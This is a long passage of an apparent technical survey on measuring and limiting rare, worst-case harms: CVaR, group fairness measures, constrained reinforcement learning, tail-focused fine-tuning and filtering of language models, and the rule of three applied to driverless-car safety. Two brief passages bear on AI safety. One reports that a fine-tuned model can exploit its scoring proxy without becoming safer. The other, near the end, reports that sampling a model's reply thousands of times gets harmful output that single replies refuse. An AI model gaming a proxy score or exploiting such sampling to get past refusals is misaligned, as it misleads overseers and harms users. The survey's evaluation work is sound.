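Williamson and Menon apply this approach to fairness between named groups. They calculate each group's average loss and then combine the averages using what they call a *fairness risk measure*. This measure must be coherent, must exceed the mean of the group losses when they are unequal, and must depend only on the distribution of losses, not on which group has which loss.

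Some natural measures of inequality fail these conditions. Suppose two equally large groups have losses of 0 and 10, and an evaluator scores the system by the mean loss plus twice the standard deviation, where lower is better. The score is 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. If the better-off group's loss rises to 10, the score improves to 10, although nobody has gained. An increase in someone's loss can never improve CVaR.

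CVaR also connects two well-known positions in political philosophy. As α approaches zero, it becomes the loss of the worst-off group, and minimizing it follows John Rawls's maximin principle. At α = 1 it is the average loss, which Williamson and Menon link to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who chooses without knowing which group they will belong to. Between these extremes, it is the average loss over the worst-off groups that together make up a share α. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) states this in the dual form, where each group's weight can rise to at most 1/α times its usual level.

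Evaluators can also combine the two methods the other way around. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) calculates CVaR separately within each named group, which measures the average loss among the worst-served members of each.

### Learning without group labels

Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses a vicious circle in which a minority gets worse service, leaves, contributes less training data and so gets even worse service. Its method trains models to minimize the worst average loss under reweighting of the data. It limits the total amount of reweighting, whereas CVaR caps each weight, but the guarantee is similar. Given a minimum size for the smallest group, the method puts an upper limit on every group's expected loss.

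Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then simulated how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 under ordinary training to 4.0, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

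This evidence is encouraging but limited. The "minority users" were people assigned to retype minority tweets, and the changes over time were simulated. The training loss also varied with the probability the model gave each next word, so it contained more information than a yes-or-no error would. Hashimoto and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the cases it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. It can also wrongly treat outliers or deliberately planted bad data as a minority.

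Later results on patient data were less promising. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that no method consistently beat ordinary training, either overall or for the worst-off group. Some of the patient groups were small, though, so the study could have missed real differences.

### Choosing α

A smaller α protects smaller groups. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 as the usual choices in finance, but these have no special meaning for safety. For the taxi update, CVaR over each trip's risk given its group depends on α as follows:

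| α | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 10 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 0.05 or less | 10 | 40 |

The update looks like an improvement at any α above 0.35. At α = 0.1, the tail includes as many of A's trips as B's, which dilutes the increase. The full increase appears only when α is no larger than B's share of all trips.

Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest basing α on the smallest group that the evaluator definitely wants to protect. In the warfarin data, protecting patients over 50 of every race meant setting α to 5%. The evaluator can instead choose the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest α at which CVaR stays within it. If the taxi company will accept 20 harms per million trips, that α is about 11.7%, so any mix of A and B trips that makes up at least that share of the total is within the limit. This is probably more informative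 than a single CVaR, because readers learn how small a group can be before the guarantee stops applying.

A small α also has a disadvantage, because CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. At α = 0.05, A's rate could rise from 5 to 40 without changing CVaR, while the average rose from 6.75 to 40. One remedy is a weighted mix of the mean and CVaR, which *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) uses when steering an image generator. Another is to report both the mean and CVaR.

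### How CVaR differs from a strict worst case

CVaR is still an average, so it can hide an extreme case within the tail. Suppose that, of the ten worst episodes in 100, nine have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 160. Their average is 25, which meets Tetteh and Fleming's budget, even though one episode's cost was more than six times that budget. A strict worst-case rule would reject this system. But it would also treat a disaster that happens once in a billion episodes the same as one that happens every day, and the worst recorded result cannot improve as testing continues.

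For groups, the strict alternative is to measure the largest gap between any group and the average. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that testing for such a gap on randomly sampled data can require a number of cases proportional to the number of groups. If the test uses CVaR over the gaps, the number of cases grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, so the number of cases would scale with 32 instead of 1,024. This reduction is possible because the test can miss gaps in very small groups. It requires a fixed α and disappears if α shrinks to the size of a single group. The test also checks only whether there is a gap above some size, without measuring it accurately.

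### Few observations and heavy tails

An estimate of CVaR uses only a fraction of the data. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, it is the average of the ten worst, and with α = 0.01 it is the single worst episode. Suppose each episode has a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise has no loss, so that the true CVaR is 100. A test of 100 episodes has about a one in five chance of including seven or fewer losses, which would give an estimate of 70 or less. If there are more than ten losses, the estimate is still only 100, so the average estimate is too low, at about 88. CVaR estimates tend to be too low in general because they use the threshold that gives the lowest value on that particular sample.

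When evaluators calculate CVaR over groups, noise usually makes the estimate too high instead of too low. Suppose 20 equally large groups face the same risk, with four injuries expected in each. By chance alone, the worst group will have about eight on average, so CVaR at α = 0.05 will be about twice the true rate. Li, Namkoong and Xia reduce this problem by splitting the data. They use one part to estimate which people are at high risk and the other to measure how much harm those people suffer, and they also correct for errors in the first step.

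CVaR is harder to use when losses have a very heavy tail. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is x^(−a) for every x above 1, where a smaller a means that extreme losses are more common. CVaR is then a/(a − 1) times VaR, which is 1.5 times VaR for a = 3 and 11 times for a = 1.1. When a is 1 or less, CVaR is infinite, although VaR is still finite. A test would still produce a finite figure in that case, because the average of any sample is finite, but the figure would tend to keep growing as more data came in. Liang and Yu avoid this problem by assuming that costs lie between fixed bounds. That assumption is reasonable for a score of image quality, but much less so for the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic.

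## Training systems to limit the average or the worst cases

Developers can try to limit the average harm or the worst cases during training. Much of the research concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the total reward from one episode is the *return*. *Constrained reinforcement learning* assigns a cost to each unsafe step and limits the average cost per episode.

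### A budget for the average cost

The aim is to find the policy that

maximizes J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Here J_R is the average return, J_C is the average cost per episode and d is the budget. Many algorithms turn this into a single score:

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The *multiplier* λ sets how much reward the policy loses for each unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm changes the policy to raise the score at the current λ, and then it updates λ:

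λ ← max(0, λ + s(J_C − d))

where s is a small step size. If the average cost is above the budget, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. If it is below the budget, λ falls, though never below zero.

The update uses only the average cost. Suppose the budget is 25. One policy has a cost of 30 in every episode, and another has a cost of 600 in five episodes out of 100 and no cost in the rest. Both average 30, so both lose 5λ from their score and λ rises by the same amount. But the average cost in the worst 10% of episodes is 30 for the first policy and 300 for the second.

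### How standard algorithms did in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large this tail gets in practice. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, the robot has to do things like reach a goal or press a button among hazards, and each violation adds to the cost. They trained policies with five standard algorithms, all of which try to keep the average cost within the budget, and ran each finished policy for 100 new episodes:

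| Task | Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Average cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
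| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

(Each row averages one to four training runs.)

In the worst 10% of episodes, the cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But the average cost was also about two to three and a half times the budget in eight of the nine rows. Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget while exceeding it in the worst episodes, and its return was about a ninth of the best algorithms' return on the same task. A developer who looked at average cost and average return would therefore have found a problem in every row. The table is stronger evidence that these algorithms fail to enforce their budget than that the average hides this failure.

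One of the paper's later experiments comes closer to showing a policy that works but whose average hides its worst episodes. With a single hazard in PointGoal1, a policy trained with the paper's own algorithm earned a return of 27.9 and stayed within the cost budget of 25 in 90 of 100 episodes. The other ten had an average cost of 40.9. Even if the 90 had all used the full budget, the overall average would have been only 26.6, and it was probably well below that. The policy therefore very likely met the budget on average, while its worst 10% of episodes averaged 1.6 times the budget.

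### Stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on two of the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs:

- Some runs trained a model to predict whether the robot could still avoid a violation, and pursued reward only where it could.
- Some gave the policy a running figure for how much of its budget was left, and replaced the reward with a penalty once it had overspent.
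- Some raised λ in response to the costliest recent episodes instead of the average.
- Some predicted the whole distribution of future cost for each possible action and penalized its upper end.

None of them worked. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1, where it often rose, and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. A robot that gets no reward isn't necessarily safe, as SAC-Lagrangian's result on PointGoal2 also shows.

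The failure may be partly due to how these methods were set up. The runs that adjusted λ used the ten most recent episodes, so the worst 10% was a single episode, which is a very noisy signal. Each configuration also had only one training run. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, in which case no penalty could separate unsafe from useful behaviour.

### Success in locomotion

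The results were much better in four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 308 and a worst-10% cost of 597. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, which penalizes the upper quarter of the predicted cost distribution, reduced both to zero while keeping most of the return (2,868 against 3,255). OQ-SAC kept the worst-10% cost within the budget in every run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

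But this success doesn't seem to depend on training against the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized the average predicted cost also had a worst-10% cost of zero on HalfCheetah, and it did slightly better than the full version on Hopper, a one-legged robot. In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian also became safe on both tasks when its target for average cost during training was 10 or 5 instead of 25.

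A stricter limit on the average cost can be enough to control the worst cases, because costs are never negative and CVaR is therefore at most the average divided by α. With α = 0.1, an average cost of 2.5 guarantees that the worst 10% of cases average no more than 25. The stricter limit is demanding, but an algorithm can pursue it without estimating the tail.

The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from whether safe behaviour also earns a high return. A runner can slow down slightly and still cover a lot of ground. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with high returns on both. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns. Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while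 the worst-10% cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The pattern isn't consistent, however, because with two hazards the policy earned nothing and had a worst-10% cost of 116. Each setting also had only one training run. At least one method controlled the tail in each locomotion task and none did in any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could also be responsible.

### Learning from the worst episodes

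Other methods make CVaR itself the objective. They usually apply it to returns, so here CVaR is the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes, and higher is better.

Two methods from 2015 started much of this work. One, by Yinlam Chow and colleagues, used *dynamic programming*, which solves a long problem one step at a time. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) notes that such methods work only when the developer knows how the environment responds to each action. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds that ordinary dynamic programming can't optimize the CVaR of a whole episode directly, because it doesn't break down into a CVaR for each step.

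Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor instead derived a formula for improving a policy from sampled episodes. The algorithm runs N episodes, keeps the worst αN and changes the policy in the direction

(1/αN) Σ (R_i − v) ∇ log π(τ_i)

The sum covers only the αN episodes with the lowest returns. R_i is the return of episode i, v is the highest return among these episodes, and ∇ log π(τ_i) is the change that would make the actions in episode i more likely. Since R_i − v is never positive, each update can only make the actions in bad episodes less likely and never directly reinforces successful actions.

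*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) describes three problems with this method. First, it wastes data, because at α = 0.05 it discards 95% of the episodes. Second, it discards the best episodes, which are most likely to contain a good strategy. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem "blindness to success". Third, if all the worst episodes have the same return, every R_i − v is zero and the policy doesn't change. This is most likely early in training, when a robot in a maze, for example, may fail in the same way every time.

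A betting game shows how the method can make a policy too cautious. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, but it leaves the player with nothing in 74% of games. Betting nothing is safe but gains nothing. A much better cautious strategy is to bet an eighth of the tokens each time, which gains about 1.2 tokens on average even in the worst fifth of games. When Mead and colleagues used the older method to train a policy on this game with α = 0.2, the policy learned to bet nothing.

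Their alternative keeps every episode but limits how much a high return can count. The algorithm maximizes the average of min(R, C), where R is the return and C is a cap. With a cap of 10, returns of 4, 12 and 50 count as 4, 10 and 10. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for taking risks to get returns above the cap, but the policy can still learn from episodes with such returns.

With the right cap, the policy that maximizes this capped average also maximizes CVaR. The reason is that

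E[min(R, C)] = C − E[(C − R)₊]

while Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, rewritten for returns, is

CVaR_α(R) = max over C of { C − (1/α) E[(C − R)₊] }

For a fixed C, the policy that minimizes the average shortfall E[(C − R)₊] is best under either expression. The right C is the best policy's VaR, the return that separates its worst fraction α of episodes from the rest.

Nobody knows that value in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training. After each update, it moves C part of the way towards the current policy's VaR. It also keeps C above a floor, typically just above the return of a policy that does nothing. Without the floor, a poor policy's VaR could be so low that almost every episode would reach the cap and count the same, and there would again be nothing to learn from. The algorithm then spreads the capped return over the steps of the episode. If the running total of reward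 goes 6, 9, 14 and the cap is 10, the three steps count as 6, 3 and 1.

Mead and colleagues tested this in a maze where the shortest route passes a spot guarded 20% of the time, with a large random penalty if the guard is there. At α = 0.05, the best policy takes a longer route around that spot. The agent learned the longer route in all six runs with capping, but never reached the goal in six runs with the older method. With a modernized version of the older method, it found the longer route in two runs and the shortest route in one, and failed in the other three.

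Capping depends on a good choice of floor, though. In the maze, setting the floor at the theoretically correct cap worked badly, because the policy settled on the simpler route past the guard before discovering the other one. In a simulated moon landing, a floor based on doing nothing didn't work consistently, and the researchers had to train an ordinary policy first to find a better floor. In Luo and Delage's own maze, capping also didn't find the cautious route in every run, even with the correct threshold. Their method adds a term based on VaR, which can learn from all the episodes step by step, and it settled on the cautious route. They haven't proved that the VaR part always converges. All these tests are also small simulations in which the researchers knew what cautious behaviour should look like.

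### Fine-tuning language models on their worst answers

Developers often fine-tune language models with a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the average predicted reward. In 2024 Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues replaced this average with CVaR at a fixed α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made α an input, so that an operator can choose how cautious the model should be after training. The objective is

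maximize E_α E_x [ CVaR_α(G) ]

where x is a prompt and G is the reward for an answer, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. During training, the algorithm picks a prompt and an α, generates several answers, estimates a threshold for bad ones and adjusts the model to reduce how far answers fall below it.

The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model. In one of them the model continued a piece of text, and a classifier estimated the probability that the continuation was toxic. The table gives the average estimate over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs:

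| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Adjustable α | 0.105 | 0.083 |

Training at α = 0.9, which is close to training on the average, left the worst 20% of outputs nearly three times as toxic as training at α = 0.1 did. Focusing on the tail did not visibly worsen results over the worst 80%, where the model trained at α = 0.1 scored slightly better. The same was true in a test of harmful answers, so the ability to turn caution down may not have been very useful for safety in these tests. In a third test, which involved writing positive film reviews, the model trained at α = 0.1 did much better over the worst 20% but worse over the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89), although results varied a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues report that the adjustable model also performed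 about as well as separately trained ones in tests of larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B.

The theory behind the method shows that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm converges to a point where small changes no longer help, and a model that does well at the trained values of α does nearly as well at values in between. Neither result limits how harmful the answers are.

The objective also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt, over the answers the model might give, and then takes an ordinary average over prompts. It therefore targets the worst answers the model might give to each prompt. If a model always answered 1% of prompts harmfully and the rest safely, those prompts would count for only 1% of the objective, just as in ordinary training. So a harm concentrated among people who ask a particular kind of question could remain hidden.

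The scores in all of these tests came from a classifier or cost model, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit such a proxy without becoming safer. They also used a different language model, Gemma 4, to compare answers for safety. Its ratings favored the adjustable model over nearly all the simpler alternatives, but in most comparisons slightly favored models trained separately for each α over the adjustable one. This check makes it less likely that the results reflect quirks of one scoring model, but no people rated the answers, and none of the scores measures whether the answers were useful.

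### Filtering answers to meet a tail limit

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and filter its answers. The developer first collects a sample of prompts, generates many answers to each, and gets both human ratings and automatic scores for how harmful they are. For each possible cutoff on the automatic score, the procedure then does the following:

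1. It keeps the answers that score below the cutoff.
2. It takes the worst human rating among those answers for each prompt.
3. It calculates CVaR over the prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.

The developer uses the highest cutoff for which the result stays below a chosen limit at that cutoff and at all lower ones. In use, the system generates answers until one scores below the cutoff, and it can decline to respond if none does. The procedure counts a refusal as harmless.

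With 95% confidence, the CVaR of the human ratings will then be within the limit. This is only approximately true for the main version of the method, though the approximation improves as the sample grows. Two other versions are valid for any sample size but reject more answers than necessary. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scores agree poorly with the human ratings, but the cutoff is then lower, so the system has to generate more answers before it finds one it can use.

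This method calculates CVaR across prompts, so unlike the fine-tuning objective, it also limits concentrated harm. If harm is scored from 0 to 1 and the worst 10% of prompts must average at most 0.25, then any group with at least 10% of prompts must also average at most 0.25. A group with only 1% of prompts could still average 1.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a toxicity classifier called Detoxify in place of human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it to produce the automatic scores. CVaR stayed within the limit, and the system had to generate fewer answers when the two sets of scores agreed more closely. The experiment therefore confirms that the statistics work, but it doesn't show that the filter limits harm as people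 would judge it.

The guarantee also holds only if future prompts resemble those in the sample, a serious restriction for a public chatbot. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) studies the same problem under changing conditions, which it simulates by selecting more and more toxic answers over time. It also uses Detoxify instead of human raters.

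### Training for the worst-off named group

If developers know which groups they want to protect, they can train on the group with the highest loss. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) solves

min over models of max over g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups that are currently doing badly, so that later updates focus on them.

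*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes group DRO's improvement for the worst-off group as considerable, and says that researchers treat its accuracy on that group as an upper bound for a given dataset. But group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and simpler methods can perform similarly. One is to train a model normally and then retrain only its last layer on a smaller set with equal numbers from each group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) argues for balancing the training data itself.

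Balancing doesn't always work, because the smallest group isn't necessarily the hardest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that weighting groups by the inverse of their size did not give a robust model on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. It also showed that for neural networks there may be no fixed set of weights that gives the same result as group DRO.

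Protecting the worst-off group can raise total harm. Suppose group A makes up 95% of users and group B 5%. One model makes errors on 4% of A's requests and 30% of B's, and another makes errors on 8% and 12%. Group DRO selects the second model because its worst group error rate is 12% instead of 30%. But the average error rate rises from 5.3% to 8.2%, and A's error rate doubles. These increases depend on which models are available, and they can be small. The majority fared only slightly worse in the autocomplete experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues, which used a related method.

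Developers now also apply group DRO to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty so that easy ones don't dominate training. *TPO* (2026), a paper on training with human preferences, points out that group DRO assumes the mix of cases within each group stays the same. If the people in a group start asking different questions, or if a badly served subgroup grows, the group's loss can rise even though its weight in training was right for the original data.

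## Estimating harms too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Breaking down a harm rate, averaging its tail and training against its worst cases all require some recorded harms, but a test of ordinary size may record none. Even then, an evaluator can use the test to put an upper bound on the true rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system causes harm with probability p, independently of every other use. The chance of no harm in n uses is then (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so the evaluator rules out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains solves

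(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. That gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It works well when n is above about 30.

For example, if 3,000 test conversations produce no harm, the upper bound is one harm per 1,000 conversations. For a service that holds ten million conversations a day, that bound allows for up to 10,000 harms a day. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. One harm in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

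The limit is much weaker for a small group. If a group accounts for 5% of exposure, only n/20 of the trials involve it, so observing no harm gives an upper bound of 60/n on its harm rate. Lowering that bound to 3/n requires twenty times as many trials overall, unless the evaluator can test the group directly. Direct testing is often possible with questions to a chatbot but much harder with traffic.

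### How many miles it takes to measure road deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used American rates for 2013 as the human benchmark:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
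| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

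The last row uses the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. The two constants set a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an equally dangerous fleet safer and an 80% chance of recognizing one that really is safer. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, confirming a small improvement takes a very large number of miles. For a fleet 5% safer than humans, the required distance is 215 billion miles.

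A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving before releasing them. Schneier still cited that argument in *AI vs. Human Drivers* in December 2025.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the formulas behind the figures in the billions assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 11 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 99 deaths, but it greatly affects the figures for larger improvements. For a fleet 80% safer than humans, the formula gives about 177 million miles, which is too few because even no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer. An exact calculation gives about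 580 million. Over that distance, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths and have only a 5% chance of two or fewer, while the safer fleet would have an 87% chance.

The website Driverless Future also objects that RAND counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent. It cites American figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, so the correction would raise the first requirement by about 9%, to 300 million miles.

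If a developer wants the same assurance about a situation that makes up 5% of driving, the fleet must drive 5.5 billion miles instead of 275 million. The requirement is lower if human drivers have a higher death rate in that situation, because the fleet then only has to beat that higher rate.

### What Waymo's mileage can show about deaths

Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to RAND's first threshold. At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper bound would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just below the American rate.

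However, Waymo reports deaths only as part of a category called "serious injury or worse", which contains three crashes, so anywhere from zero to three of them could have been fatal. One fatal crash would put the upper bound at 1.7 per 100 million miles, and three would put it at 2.9. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown if it hasn't obtained the police report in time.

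The mileage therefore makes a death rate several times the American average unlikely, but a single fatal crash would leave open whether Waymo's rate is below that average. The average is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it includes freeways, rural roads, trucks and motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock put the death rate for motorcycles at about twenty times the overall rate.

Much stronger evidence may come soon. In the spring of 2026 Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter, so it could reach 580 million in roughly another year and a half. That would probably be enough to detect an 80% reduction in deaths, if there is one. Reaching 11 billion miles at that pace would take more than fifty years. Kalra and Paddock's point about testing *before* release also still holds, because Waymo drove these miles in public service.

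### Failures that affect a whole fleet

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that cars running the same software can all fail for the same reason. A faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A power cut that turns off traffic signals, or an overloaded mobile network, could put hundreds of cars into the same unfamiliar situation at once.

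Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and receives twelve updates, each with a 1% chance of a fault that kills 20 people. The expected toll is 12 × 0.01 × 20, or 2.4 deaths a year. That is 1.2 per 100 million miles, the same as the American average for traffic deaths from all causes. If the deaths were independent, the chance of a year without any would be only 9%. Because they come in clusters, the chance is 89%, and the chance of two such years in a row is 79%. An evaluator who then applied the rule of three to the 400 million miles would get an upper bound of 0.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the true rate of 1.2.

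The relevant trials here are the updates, not the miles, so twelve harmless updates leave an upper bound of 22% on the chance that the next one is faulty. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles but met only two city-wide power cuts also has only two trials of how it handles them. If neither led to a serious crash, the upper bound on the chance that the next one will is 78%. Human drivers also meet dark traffic signals, but they don't all make the same mistake, as the cars in a fleet could.

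### Changes in the system and its surroundings

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers update driving software constantly. Koopman and Widen note that it is hard to decide which miles count for which version. If a major update meant that only Waymo's latest 50 million miles were relevant, and no deaths had occurred in those miles, the upper bound would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the American average. Discarding all earlier miles would usually be too strict, since most of the software probably carries over, but nobody can reliably say how much of the old evidence still applies.

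The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock report that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer.

Finally, the test has to resemble later use. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. A clean record on those roads would not put an upper limit on the rate of harm in snow or on rural highways.

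The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose author also co-wrote a reanalysis of the RAND problem, defends calculations that assume the "invariance of everything". Even under those ideal conditions, the evidence for a claim of great safety is often far too small. The rule of three is therefore a useful check on overconfidence, because a claim that fails it under ideal conditions is unlikely to pass under real ones.

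### Using other evidence

When there are too few deaths to measure a death rate directly, one option is to predict it from less severe crashes, which are far more common. The simplest method assumes that the ratio of severe to minor crashes is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's figures can be used to test this assumption for serious injuries instead of deaths. Its rate of injury crashes is 18% of the human benchmark. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so the method predicts about ten for Waymo. Waymo had three, and the chance of three or fewer would be only about 1% if the prediction were right.

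The method was too pessimistic in this case, but it can also be too optimistic. In Goodall's sample of American drivers, freeways had 70% fewer crashes per mile than other roads but no fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Predicting severe freeway crashes from minor ones would have badly underestimated them.

Waymo's injury crashes would predict about 0.6 deaths over its mileage so far, and its serious crashes about 0.2. There are too few deaths to check either figure. Koopman and Widen are also unsure how accurate such predictions will be. A shared failure that has not happened yet would not show up in the minor crashes.

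Evaluators can also use what they knew before the test. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rates of harm, which the evaluator updates with the test results. Suppose simulations and closed-track tests make it 90% likely that a fleet of self-driving cars has a tenth of the death rate of human drivers and 10% likely that it has twice the human rate. The cars then drive 100 million miles without a death. Human drivers average 1.2 deaths over that distance, so the chance of no deaths is 89% if the fleet has the lower rate and 9% if it has the higher one. The probability of the higher rate therefore falls from 10% to about 1%.

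The rule of three alone would exclude only death rates above two and a half times the human rate. But the stronger conclusion depends on the prior. If the evaluator had started with even odds, the probability that the fleet was dangerous would have fallen only to 9%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For example, if a system has ten parts, each with no failures in 300 independent tests, the bound for each part is 1%, and adding them gives 10% for the system. But if the parts' failure probabilities added up to 10%, seeing no failures in all 3,000 tests would be practically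 impossible. The correct bound on their sum is 1%.

### Asking a language model the same thing many times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request one time and comply another. An evaluator can repeat the same request thousands of times, whereas a drive through traffic can't be repeated exactly.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without any of the tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards. They first recorded one reply from each model, choosing the likeliest word at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, and another model judged which replies were harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful reply:

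| Model | Single reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

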